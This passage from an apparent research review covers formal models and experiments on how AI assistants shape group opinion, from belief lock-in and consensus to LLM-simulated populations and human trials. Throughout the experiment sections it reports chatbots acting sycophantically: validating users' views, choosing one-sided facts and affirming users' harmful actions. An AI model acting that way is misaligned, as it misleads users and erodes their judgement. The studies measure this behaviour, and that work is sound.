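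In their formal model, people try to estimate an unknown number and each take a noisy measurement of it in every round. The AI collects everyone's current estimates, combines them and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines the broadcast with their own measurements, as though the AI's information were independent, although it partly consists of what that person told the AI earlier. Estimates count in proportion to their precision, a measure of how confident their holder is. The AI multiplies the precision of each person's estimate by λ₁, and people multiply the precision of the AI's by λ₂. With N − 1 people and one AI, the population locks in if

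(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Suppose there are 100 people, each with a precision of 1, and both trust factors are 0.1. The AI adds up 100 contributions of 0.1 and has a precision of 10. Each person then adds a tenth of this, which is 1, to the precision they already have, so the old evidence is counted again at full strength. If the product of the number of people and the two trust factors is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If the product is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so the earliest evidence outweighs everything that follows.

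Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, because 100 people meet it with trust factors only slightly above 0.1. This assumes that the AI adds up people's confidence, and so becomes more confident as it hears from more of them. If it averaged their confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and people would lock in only if λ₂ were above 1, meaning that they trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to reduce their trust as the group grows, which also weakens the effect of group size.

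The theorem proves that the locked-in estimate is "false" in the sense that it is never exactly right, but it may be very close. Even if everyone trusts the AI fully, the population settles roughly on the average of its first measurements. With 100 people, the error of that average is typically about a tenth of the error of a single measurement. The more serious problem is that the population can no longer learn. If the true number changed after lock-in, people would be too confident in the old one to notice.

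Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. In each run, 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and another copy played a trusted authority. In each round, the authority read everyone's statements and issued a combined one. The simulated people then read it and revised their views. The authority learned by reading the statements, without retraining. On all four topics, opinions converged to nearly the same point. In a run about the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the simulated people started in two camps, with an average opinion near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were around 0.9.

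The formal model predicts the convergence but not the extremity, because it has no mechanism that moves people beyond the range of their early evidence. All four topics ended near 0.9 or 0.1, probably because of how the language models combine and rewrite opinions. Some simulated people's statements became more hedged rather than more extreme, at a rate that varied with the language model. The runs also included no outside evidence that could have contradicted the authority. Qiu and colleagues call this a gap because beliefs are locked in only if they can withstand such evidence.

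### How a shared assistant weights people's knowledge

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* examines whose information survives when people talk to each other as well as to an AI trained on their beliefs. Nobody receives new evidence after the start. People update by DeGroot's rule but give some weight to the AI's output, which changes according to

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's beliefs

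The closer ρ is to 0, the faster the AI updates. The weights in the average represent how much each group contributes to the training data. Everyone ends up with the same belief, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that belief and the unweighted average of everyone's original information.

In an example population, two-thirds of people belong to a majority group whose original beliefs average 1, and the rest belong to a minority whose original beliefs average 0, so the best collective estimate is 0.67. If people are four times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups, conversation alone leads them to 0.75, a learning gap of 0.083, because members of the majority hear mostly each other. The table applies the paper's equations to this population.

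| Majority's share of training weight | Weight people give the AI | Gap with fast updating (ρ near 0) | Gap with slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67, its share of the population | majority 0.1, minority 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | both groups 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.193 |

In the first row, an AI that updates quickly makes the collective estimate worse than having no AI, and one that updates slowly makes it better. The AI starts with a weighted average of everyone's original beliefs. Slow updating preserves that average, so the final consensus stays close to it. Fast updating soon replaces it with current beliefs, which the majority has already influenced too much. In the second row, the initial average is itself skewed towards the majority, so preserving it does more damage.

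The paper's main theorem concerns designers who don't know exactly how segregated the population is or how much each group will rely on the AI. If the AI updates faster than some threshold, practically no choice of training weights improves learning in every case, but if it updates more slowly, a range of choices does. This result depends on the AI starting from people's original information, because slow updating would also preserve a bad starting point.

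If a two-thirds majority receives more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the AI always makes learning worse, and the learning gap widens as segregation increases. Giving extra training weight to the minority can improve learning when segregation is moderate and people give the AI little weight, because it offsets the majority's dominance. Favouring the minority makes learning worse when segregation is low or very high.

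The paper also recommends several local AIs over one global AI. This is compatible with the case for pooling feedback in the political-sorting model, because the local AIs specialize by topic. Each learns from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic and then informs everyone about it, which gives more weight to people who know the answer. The assistants in the political-sorting model all cover the same topics and differ in which side trains them, so separating them removes feedback from people who disagree.

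### Accurate predictions that produce consensus

In *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (2026), Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner model a platform that predicts each person's opinion separately and shows them matching content. They find that it can bring everyone to agreement, whereas the earlier examples suggest that personal assistants preserve disagreement and shared ones remove it.

In each round, each person starts with a weighted average of their original opinion and the platform's prediction, with weight β on the prediction. People then influence one another under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with this average in place of the original opinion. The platform observes the resulting opinions and uses them as its next predictions.

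Suppose that everyone talks to everyone and that, in each round, people give equal weight to the others' average opinion and their own initial opinion. Without the platform, their opinions settle at half their original spread. With the platform, a third of the spread remains when β is 0.5 and 9 per cent when β is 0.9, and the population approaches full consensus as β approaches 1. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for general networks under certain conditions.

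When a person relies on the platform, they are pulled back towards the opinion they held in the previous round, after their peers had influenced it, rather than towards their original opinion. Each round of social influence therefore builds on the last instead of partly wearing off. This helps to erase disagreement, even though the platform doesn't push anyone towards the average. In the minimal model, an echo could instead prolong disagreement, because it displaced contact with other people rather than a person's memory of their original view.

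ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a summary for general readers, stresses that this happens even when the predictions are perfectly accurate. It leaves competing platforms for future research, but they would not by themselves prevent it, because the result would be the same as with one platform as long as each predicted its own users accurately.

The platform can also connect people who never talk to each other. If it observes only some users and extrapolates to the rest, people who ignore their peers still receive predictions that reflect other people's opinions. Wu and colleagues prove that the whole population can reach consensus this way if opinions spread within the observed group and everyone relies heavily on the predictions. With competing platforms, each would extrapolate only from its audience, so how users sort across platforms would matter again.

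### Assistants that lag behind their users

Slow retraining keeps an assistant close to its earlier position, so its effect depends on that position. In the political-sorting model, the earlier position is neutral, so slow retraining has a moderating effect. In the aggregation model, the earlier position is a record of people's original information, which is useful if the training weights are fair. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a personal assistant that falls back on its user's own past.

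Each of their simulated users has an assistant that learns the user's values with a delay and pulls the user towards the values it has learned. Meanwhile, the values that suit the society keep changing, and users adapt to them through experience. If the change is steady, a user without other social contact lags behind it by

(v/w)(1 + a/λ)

where v is the speed of the change, w is how quickly users learn from experience, a is the strength of the assistant's influence and λ is how quickly the assistant learns. (This λ is a learning rate, like η in the earlier models.) With the default values of 0.1 for both a and λ, the assistant doubles the lag. If it learned ten times more slowly, the lag would be eleven times as large as without an assistant. Faster learning always helps here, because it keeps the assistant from holding on to values that its user would otherwise have left behind.

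In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant less as its picture of them becomes more out of date, which could protect them. Sycophancy makes that picture look more current than it is, so a sufficiently sycophantic assistant keeps nearly all of its use even when its picture of the user is badly outdated.

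## Simulations in which language models play the people

In nearly all the models described so far, a formula determines how a person reacts to a reply. The lock-in simulation by Qiu and colleagues is an exception, because language models played the people and expressed their changes of belief in words.

The researcher gives each simulated person a persona, a short written description that may include age, religion, politics and an opinion on the topic. In each round, a program sends the language model this persona, a record of recent conversations and a new message, with an instruction to answer as that person would. The answer usually contains a rating and a reason for it, which the program can pass on to other simulated people.

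When language models play the people, the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance how far each message moves a person. The reaction can depend on how an argument is worded and how it fits the person's other beliefs, which a single number for the message's net effect cannot represent. The researcher can also tell the assistant in plain English to agree with its user, instead of defining agreement as a multiple of the user's position.

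The drawback of using language models is that researchers cannot see why an opinion changed. As *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, the causes lie in the model's training weights, not in explicit rules. Researchers also cannot work out a threshold such as p = c on paper, so they have to change the instructions and run the simulation again. The same paper uses dialogues about 12 questions, on subjects from climate change to music, to separate three of the models' own biases: a pull towards the model's default view of the topic, a tendency to agree with whatever statement the prompt contains, and a pull towards the view of whoever starts the conversation.

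### The Invisible Hand study

Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, used the method to study how agreeing and disagreeing assistants affect group opinion. Each simulated person rates their agreement with a controversial statement, such as that parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children, on a five-point scale and gives a brief reason. In every round, the person receives a rating and a reason from someone they know and, in most conditions, from an assistant too. They remember their last four interactions, and the discussion continues for seven rounds after the first answers.

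The simulation has 50 homogeneous groups of four people with very similar profiles, and 50 mixed groups of seven. Each mixed group has one person, two others very similar to them, three less similar and one very different. People talk most often to the contacts who resemble them most. The simulation uses 50 statements, and three models play the people: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3. Grisold and Schneider report 50,000 discussions in total, although their design implies 50,000 for each model.

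They told the assistant to agree, disagree or stay neutral. They also varied the information it received about the user, giving it either none, the user's profile, or the user's answer to the statement. They compared the resulting nine conditions with discussions that had no assistant. For each statement, they calculated the absolute difference between the average last-round ratings with and without the assistant, then averaged these differences over statements and models.

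The shifts were small. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant that knew nothing about the user changed the average rating by 0.069 points, and a disagreeing one changed it by 0.123. Giving the disagreeing assistant the user's profile raised its effect to 0.211. The profile also strengthened the agreeing assistant but made no significant difference to the neutral one. The user's answer was much less useful than the profile. A disagreeing assistant that knew the answer had an effect of 0.098, significantly below the 0.123 for one that knew nothing. The neutral assistant had a larger effect in homogeneous groups than in mixed ones, at 0.123. Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people reinforce each other's views and that a neutral voice interrupts this.

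Disagreeing assistants changed people's views more than agreeing ones did, and Grisold and Schneider offer two main explanations. On some statements, people already held an extreme view by the end of a discussion without an assistant, so an agreeing assistant could not push them further, while a disagreeing one could bring them back. Training also makes language models somewhat agreeable by default, so instructing them to disagree changes their behavior more than instructing them to agree.

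The second explanation needs an extra step. The baseline is a discussion with no assistant, so an assistant's default agreeableness cannot by itself make the effect of an agreeing assistant look small. The simulated people's agreeableness could, if they already agree with each other so readily that one more agreeing voice adds nothing.

A more serious problem is that the study measures the change in a group's average rating. Suppose four people rate a statement 2, 2, 4 and 4, and an agreeing assistant pushes them to 1, 1, 5 and 5. The average is 3 before and after, so the recorded effect is zero even though the group is now more divided. Grisold and Schneider acknowledge that they measure the size of a shift and not its direction, but when people move in opposite directions the measure misses the size as well. The study therefore cannot show that validation is less harmful than contradiction.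 Cancellation may also explain why the disagreeing assistant had a smaller measured effect when it saw the user's answer. An assistant that sees each person's answer argues against it and so pushes people in opposite directions, whereas one that sees only the statement probably argues against the statement and pushes everyone the same way.

Chance also raises the figures, because an absolute difference is never negative. If the 350 people in the mixed groups gave independent ratings with a standard deviation of 1, two sets of discussions without an assistant would differ by about 0.06 on average, nearly as much as the 0.069 for the neutral assistant. For the 200 people in the homogeneous groups, the average difference would be about 0.08, so the smaller number of people may account for part of the neutral assistant's larger effect in those groups.

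Grisold and Schneider suggest that regulators might require providers to instruct their models to be neutral, to counteract extremist views, though this would somewhat reduce the diversity of opinion. They assume that neutral assistants moved the simulated people towards the centre, but their measure doesn't show whether this happened. The seven hypotheses they draw from the results are easier to defend, because they present them as propositions to be tested in experiments on people.

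### Simulated people who agree too easily

The simulated people may lean towards agreement whatever the assistant does. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, had 140 simulated people debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. They chose this puzzle because it has no correct answer that the models could default to.

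Opinions run from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one person argues for their opinion and the other accepts, rejects or ignores the argument. Accepting it moves the listener one point towards the speaker, and rejecting it moves them one point away. The simulations covered all 12 combinations of two models (Mistral and Llama), two wordings of the statement (that the ship is the same, or that it is different) and three starting populations (opinions spread evenly, two extreme camps, and a majority in strong disagreement). In almost all of them, the population came to agree with the statement. This happened with both wordings, so the outcome followed the wording and not any view about ships.

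The two models reached this outcome in different ways. Listeners played by Mistral usually accepted opinions that favoured the statement and seldom accepted opinions against it, regardless of their own opinions. Listeners played by Llama accepted nearly every opinion. The debates were also less varied than one would expect from the argument for using language. When the Mistral simulation started with two extreme camps, only 21 to 23 per cent of the speakers' sentences were unique.

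The 2025 preprint named the agreeableness and sycophancy of language models as the cause. The same group's journal article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), rejects sycophancy as the cause and instead describes one-sided persuasion, in which the simulated people more readily accept opinions that favour the statement. The preprint's acceptance rates support this explanation for Mistral, whose listeners resisted speakers who opposed the statement, but support it less well for Llama, whose listeners were persuaded by almost any speaker.

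Simulated people who give way to whoever is speaking will exaggerate the influence of every assistant. Those who are drawn to the statement will either exaggerate the influence of an assistant that endorses it and understate the influence of one that opposes it, or hardly respond to the endorsement because they would have agreed anyway. Being drawn to the statement would by itself produce a gap between agreeing and disagreeing assistants like the one in the Invisible Hand study.

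*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) gives simulated people a questionnaire with some items worded the opposite way, a standard defence against respondents who agree with everything. Somebody who agrees with every item scores 0. The paper then fits classical rules of opinion change, including DeGroot's averaging and bounded confidence, to discussions by six language models. How far the simulated people drift from the stance in their persona depends on the language model.

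Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, simulated a debate about the Ship of Theseus on networks of 100 people, with two camps and varying homophily. When people with opposing views met, a move towards endorsing the statement was more likely than a move towards rejecting it, a bias they call "agreement drift". With two equal camps played by Llama 3.1, the population converged on the agreeing side within 20 to 40 rounds in every network except the one where people met only their own side. They ran each setting only once.

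Further simulations, with ten runs per setting, gave less uniform results. Populations simulated with Llama 3.2 again shifted towards agreement when the camps were in contact. Those simulated with Gemma 3 hardly changed, and a population that began half in strong agreement and half in strong disagreement stayed that way on every network. The rules, networks and starting opinions were the same, so the difference came from the choice of language model alone.

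The Gemma result also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added the opinions of each listener's neighbours, opinions in Gemma's population began to shift. If the two camps had plenty of contact, the population moved towards agreement even when 70 per cent had started in strong disagreement. The prompt's wording may also matter, because it offers listeners the option to "IGNORE" their own original opinion, but the program counts this answer as ignoring the speaker and leaves the opinion unchanged.

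Agreement also tends to grow over the course of a conversation between language models. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a score for agreement with the previous turn rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in turns 18 to 20, while rebuttal fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Debate can entrench mistakes too. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of models answered questions that had a correct answer. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with everyone backing the wrong answer 76 per cent of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54 and 43 per cent respectively without communication. A simulated community of such agents would probably reach consensus regardless of how real people behaved.

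### A test against 391 people

Most validations of these simulations compare the overall pattern with classical models or social media data. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, instead compared each simulated person with a real one. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants then read three comments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview and rated their view again on a five-point scale. Six language models each simulated every participant, starting from that person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and initial view.

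In the table, the average difference is the human rating minus the simulated one, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The average error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction.

| Model | Average difference | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
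| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Only Llama was significantly biased in one direction after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5 Mini came closest to the human average but was off by 0.82 points for the typical individual, on a scale that spans four points. Some models were also biased on individual topics, but these biases cancelled out overall.

Real participants kept their initial view more often than the models did, but those who changed it moved further. The models made many small changes and gave too many neutral answers. The two patterns can have the same average in a single round. Over many rounds, the simulated population would drift together, whereas a real one might contain many people who never moved and a few who moved a lot.

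All six models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. The correlation between human and simulated rankings was close to zero for each. This weakens the main argument for using language, which is that a language model can respond to the content of an argument as a person would.

Wording also had an effect here, but in the opposite direction to agreement drift. Half of the participants saw a statement in favour of each topic and half saw a statement against it. Gemini's simulated people lowered their support for basic income by 0.54 points if they had seen the favourable statement and by 0.05 if they had seen the opposing one. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36. Wherever Pohl and colleagues found that wording significantly affected the models' changes of view, the simulated people had moved away from the statement they saw. Researchers therefore can't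 assume that every model leans towards agreement and correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

The simulations depended heavily on being given each person's initial views. When the models had to guess those views from demographics, personality and topic familiarity, all six got the distribution wrong, and their predictions of the final views then differed significantly from people's actual final views. Removing demographics and personality from the personas made no consistent difference. Pohl and colleagues infer a risk they call "simulation drift". Each round after the first starts from opinions generated in the previous round, so even a simulation that begins with real opinions may reach opinions from which the models predict poorly. Their experiment covers only one round, so it shows why errors might accumulate but doesn't measure how fast.

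### Personas that produce polarization

Other such simulations end in division instead of agreement, and the persona given to the model can be the cause. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, built personas from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. A typical persona gives the person's age, religion and occupation, includes lines such as "You are a strong Democrat", and lists the people and organizations the person loves and hates. The main simulations placed 500 simulated people on a Twitter-like platform for 5,000 steps and ran ten times per setting. People could share news, repost and follow one another. In this study, polarization means hostility between parties and separation in who follows whom, not a spread of opinions.

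The simulated people were already too hostile towards the other party before they interacted. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other one was about 15 points wider than among the survey respondents they represented. Every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican described Democrats the same way. On the platform, almost nobody followed a member of the other party.

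The researchers then removed partisan lines from the personas in three stages: first the lists of loves and hates, then party identity, then the 2020 vote. They kept the rest, including whether the person leaned liberal or conservative. Removing the first two layers moved the network from near-complete separation most of the way to integration, and the rate of cross-party ties approached that in real Twitter data. Removing the same lines only from the public biographies that other users saw had little effect. The platform stayed the same throughout, so the separation came from the private instructions.

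No version of the persona matched all of the real-world data. Removing the loves and hates brought feelings towards the parties into line with the survey, but the network stayed separated. With all three layers removed, 46 per cent of simulated Democrats and 22 per cent of simulated Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party. In a study of Twitter users who followed politicians, the rates were 33 per cent for liberals and 20 per cent for conservatives. Those users were probably more partisan than the general public, so even a perfect match would not have validated the personas.

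Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem is salience. A survey records what someone thinks about each question but not how much they care about it, and a persona turns every answer into an instruction that is always active. Political division stayed the same when the personas also included an unrelated passion, with half of the simulated people given the line "You love soccer" and half "You hate soccer".

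These results also bear on the strongest effect in the Invisible Hand study, the influence of an assistant that knows the user's profile. A simulated person consists largely of that profile, so an assistant that argues from it can address nearly everything the person's views are based on. Real people's views depend on much more, and in the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, participants' demographics and personality were weak predictors of how they changed their minds.

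### Where simulated people remain useful

These objections rule out using simulated people to estimate the net push or to forecast whether a real population will split. The objections matter less when the simulations are used to generate hypotheses, which only have to be worth testing. For example, the suggestion that neutral assistants matter more among like-minded people is specific enough to test on real groups.

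Comparing conditions can also work, because a bias that affects every condition equally cancels out. In the Invisible Hand study, the three models gave broadly similar results for which kinds of assistant had more effect, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96 across the conditions, but the correlations for shifts on individual statements were only 0.30 to 0.38. The ranking of conditions is therefore more trustworthy than any prediction about a particular issue, although all three models could share a bias.

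The comparison most relevant to belief validation, between an assistant that endorses a statement and one that opposes it, is unfortunately the least reliable. Suppose simulated people drift to an average of 4.5 on a 1-to-5 scale without an assistant. An endorsing assistant can then raise the average by at most 0.5, while an opposing one can lower it by up to 3.5, so the bias doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. A fairer test would include reversed statements, start from real people's recorded opinions, run for only a few rounds, and report the spread as well as the average. Michailidis and colleagues add that researchers should publish their personas word for word, remove parts of them to see what changes, and vary the component they want to draw conclusions about.

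Simulations can also show that a conclusion is fragile. For example, the same debate had opposite outcomes with Llama and Gemma. When the question is how a group of AI agents will behave with one another, the agents don't need to resemble people, and their readiness to agree is a finding about that group.

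## Experiments that measure how far a conversation moves people

Language models that simulate people shift their stated opinions too readily to show how far a conversation moves a real person, so estimates of the net push have to come from experiments on human participants. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion, talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and state their opinion again. Researchers report the shift in points or standard deviations, which can be converted to p with simple arithmetic.

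### From a shift to a net push

If an experiment records how far people are from neutral before and after the chat, the net push is

p = (change after the chat − change in the control group) / starting distance

Suppose participants average 0.50 from neutral before the chat and 0.53 after it, while a control group that talks about something else goes from 0.50 to 0.49. The chat accounts for a difference of 0.04, so p is 0.04/0.50, or 0.08. The control group is needed because people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, whatever they did in between.

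Other experiments sort people by the side they lean towards and compare the averages of the two sides. In the minimal model, a conversation multiplies every position by 1 + p, so it also multiplies the gap between the sides by 1 + p, and

p = change in the gap / gap without the chat

This version needs no neutral point, and a push that moves everyone the same way doesn't affect it. If a chatbot moves everyone 0.1 to the right, the gap stays the same and p is zero. Under the first formula, the same chatbot has a positive p if most participants were already on the right. An assistant with a political lean can therefore look sycophantic in an experiment that reports only extremity.

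### Political attitudes

Some of the clearest evidence for a positive p comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje, Meryl Ye and colleagues that reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default chatbot, a second with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and a third with a chatbot instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics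 of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

In *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, Iyer (2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly change extremity, although the researchers had predicted an increase.

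The size of p depends on how far from neutral people were at the start. If they started 20 points from neutral on average, p is 0.13 for the validating chatbot and −0.11 for the questioning one. At 40 points, p is 0.07 and −0.06, and at 60 points, it is 0.04 and −0.04. Few people are close to neutral on abortion or gun control, so the values closer to zero are more plausible. For the unprompted chatbot, p is near zero.

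In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini, and the researchers varied whether the chatbot offered facts. People who talked to the validating version ended up more extreme than those who talked to the disagreeing version only when the chatbot offered facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, but the one-sided facts changed people's attitudes.

This experiment comes close to testing a step the radicalizing models depend on, in which a person who hears their own view repeated moves further out. Agreement alone apparently did little. The result also fits poorly with the feedback in the model by Ghosh and colleagues, which multiplies how strongly an assistant echoes the user by how much the user enjoys flattery, because enjoyment and belief change had different causes in the experiment. It better matches the factual sycophant of Chandra and colleagues,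 which picks true statements that suit the user. But if the researchers divided the participants evenly, each group had only about 240 people, and they could easily have missed a small effect of agreement.

### Decisions

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced 10 of 30 decision tasks, which the researchers took from an earlier study so that they could not choose tasks to suit a result. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 per cent inflation. After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot, running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, for two and a half to four minutes.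 The conversation opened with a pre-written message, which they could edit, describing the task and their leaning.

In the baseline condition, the chatbot's instructions imitated the style of consumer products such as ChatGPT. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised were on the user's side. The chat nevertheless drew the two sides closer together. Without it, the average choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down were 1.028 standard deviations apart. The chat reduced this gap by 0.216, so p is −0.216/1.028, or −0.21, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.28 to −0.14.

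A third condition added an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77 per cent, and the chat reduced the gap by only 0.033 standard deviations, which was not significant. That gives a p of −0.03, with an interval of about −0.10 to 0.04. Sycophancy pushed people outwards, but only enough to cancel the moderating effect of the chat itself.

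The baseline estimate of −0.21 probably overstates the effect. Three of the tasks offer only two options, and most people choose the one they lean towards, so any change of mind, even a random one, narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's stated certainty about the better option, the average effect shrank by about a third, from −0.207 to −0.134 standard deviations (both figures adjust for differences between tasks and participants).

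A population can remain almost as divided after the gap between its sides shrinks. If the sides are equal in size, a gap of 1.028 standard deviations accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in choices. Reducing the gap by 0.216 standard deviations would lower the overall spread by 5 per cent, unless people on the same side also moved closer to one another.

It is also unclear whether people moved towards neutral, because many of the tasks have no neutral position. A tax bill, for example, has a correct answer, and a chatbot that hints at the answer draws people on both sides towards it. Such a chatbot is more like Rodrigo's oracle, which gives everyone the same report, than a belief-validating assistant that tones down each user's view. In the minimal model, a p of −0.21 would shrink the shared lean as well as the spread. In the experiment, people who leaned up came down by 0.113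 standard deviations and people who leaned down went up by 0.103, so the average hardly moved. The measured p therefore applies to the equation for the spread, but not necessarily to the one for the lean.

### Expert predictions and other models

Most specialists would have expected a positive p. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Nearly 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. Asked what would happen if it was, 82 per cent expected it to push the two sides apart, and 10 per cent expected a moderating effect at least as large as the real one. About three-quarters of those who predicted moderation thought that more sycophancy would moderate people more. Only six of the 249 correctly predicted that the chatbot would moderate people and that sycophancy would weaken this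 effect.

The researchers also compared the chatbot with 54 other models from eight companies. They sent each model the 60 standard opening messages, one for each task and leaning, and counted the considerations in its first replies. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Models had become slightly more sycophantic since 2024, but the increase was not significant, and at that rate they would take ten years to match the more sycophantic version.

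Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this last difference is only marginally significant. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, but the comparison was with chatbots that disagreed. People may want an assistant that takes their side but not one that exaggerates. This matters for the models in which assistants learn from ratings, because a shared assistant drifts to an extreme only if users reward replies stronger than their own views.

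### Why the results differ

This may be because Rathje and colleagues told their chatbot to be sycophantic, whereas the baseline chatbot in the decision experiment behaved much as assistants do by default. The table compares the two studies condition by condition.

| Chatbot | Political attitudes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Told to support the user | p positive, perhaps 0.04 to 0.13 | p about −0.03, not distinguishable from zero |
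| Default or similar | p near zero | p about −0.21 |
| Told to challenge the user | p negative, perhaps −0.04 to −0.11 | not tested |

In both studies, telling the chatbot to support the user raised p, and a default chatbot did not make people more extreme. Instructions therefore explain much of the difference between their headline findings, but not why p is lower for decisions in both rows that can be compared.

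Another possible explanation is the difference between attitudes and decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann can partly test this, because some of their tasks ask for a judgement about fairness or public policy. They found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, and the estimate was negative in 25 of the 30 tasks. But none of the tasks resembles gun control or abortion, on which many people have long-held views that they regard as part of who they are. The researchers acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on such subjects. The effect may depend on whether people are new to a question or have already heard most of the arguments.

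The third candidate explanation is the information in the replies. Someone who has just read about an investment task has probably missed something, and even a flattering assistant may mention it. Several results support this. On tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on the gap better than agreement or flattery did. People who had made a mistake on the comprehension questions, and so had more to learn, moved closer together by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the others, although this difference was not significant.

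The results from the two versions of the chatbot also suggest where p would change sign. As the share of considerations favouring the user rose from 62 to 77 per cent, the effect on the gap rose by about 0.012 standard deviations per percentage point. The slope across all tasks and both versions is similar, at 0.011. If this trend continued, the effect would reach zero at about 80 per cent, and p would be about 0.2 at 100 per cent. A chatbot instructed to validate someone's view of gun control could well exceed 80 per cent, which would reconcile the two studies. However, this extrapolates beyond the range the decision experiment tested, and counterarguments on familiar political questions probably carry less new information, so the effect may reach zero at a lower percentage.

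Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or other harms. In one experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that had only their account of it. In a regression reported in the 2025 preprint of the same title, sycophantic replies raised people's ratings of how far they were in the right by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. According to Iyer, the researchers attribute this to sycophantic replies mentioning the other person less often.

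That comparison was between a sycophantic assistant and a non-sycophantic one. It had no group without an assistant, so it measures the difference between two values of p but not the sign of either. People who get no advice might also become surer that they are in the right after describing the conflict.

### When the assistant chooses the examples

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of replies that carry no useful information. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence that obeyed the rule, stated their guess and rated how likely their guess was to be right. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences, and the researchers varied how it chose them.

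| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became more confident, but hardly any found the rule. Yet in the decision experiment, similar chatbots made people more accurate. This is probably because the chatbot could explain how tax bands work in the decision experiment, but only gave examples in the rule game. An example chosen to fit a guess can't show that the guess is too narrow.

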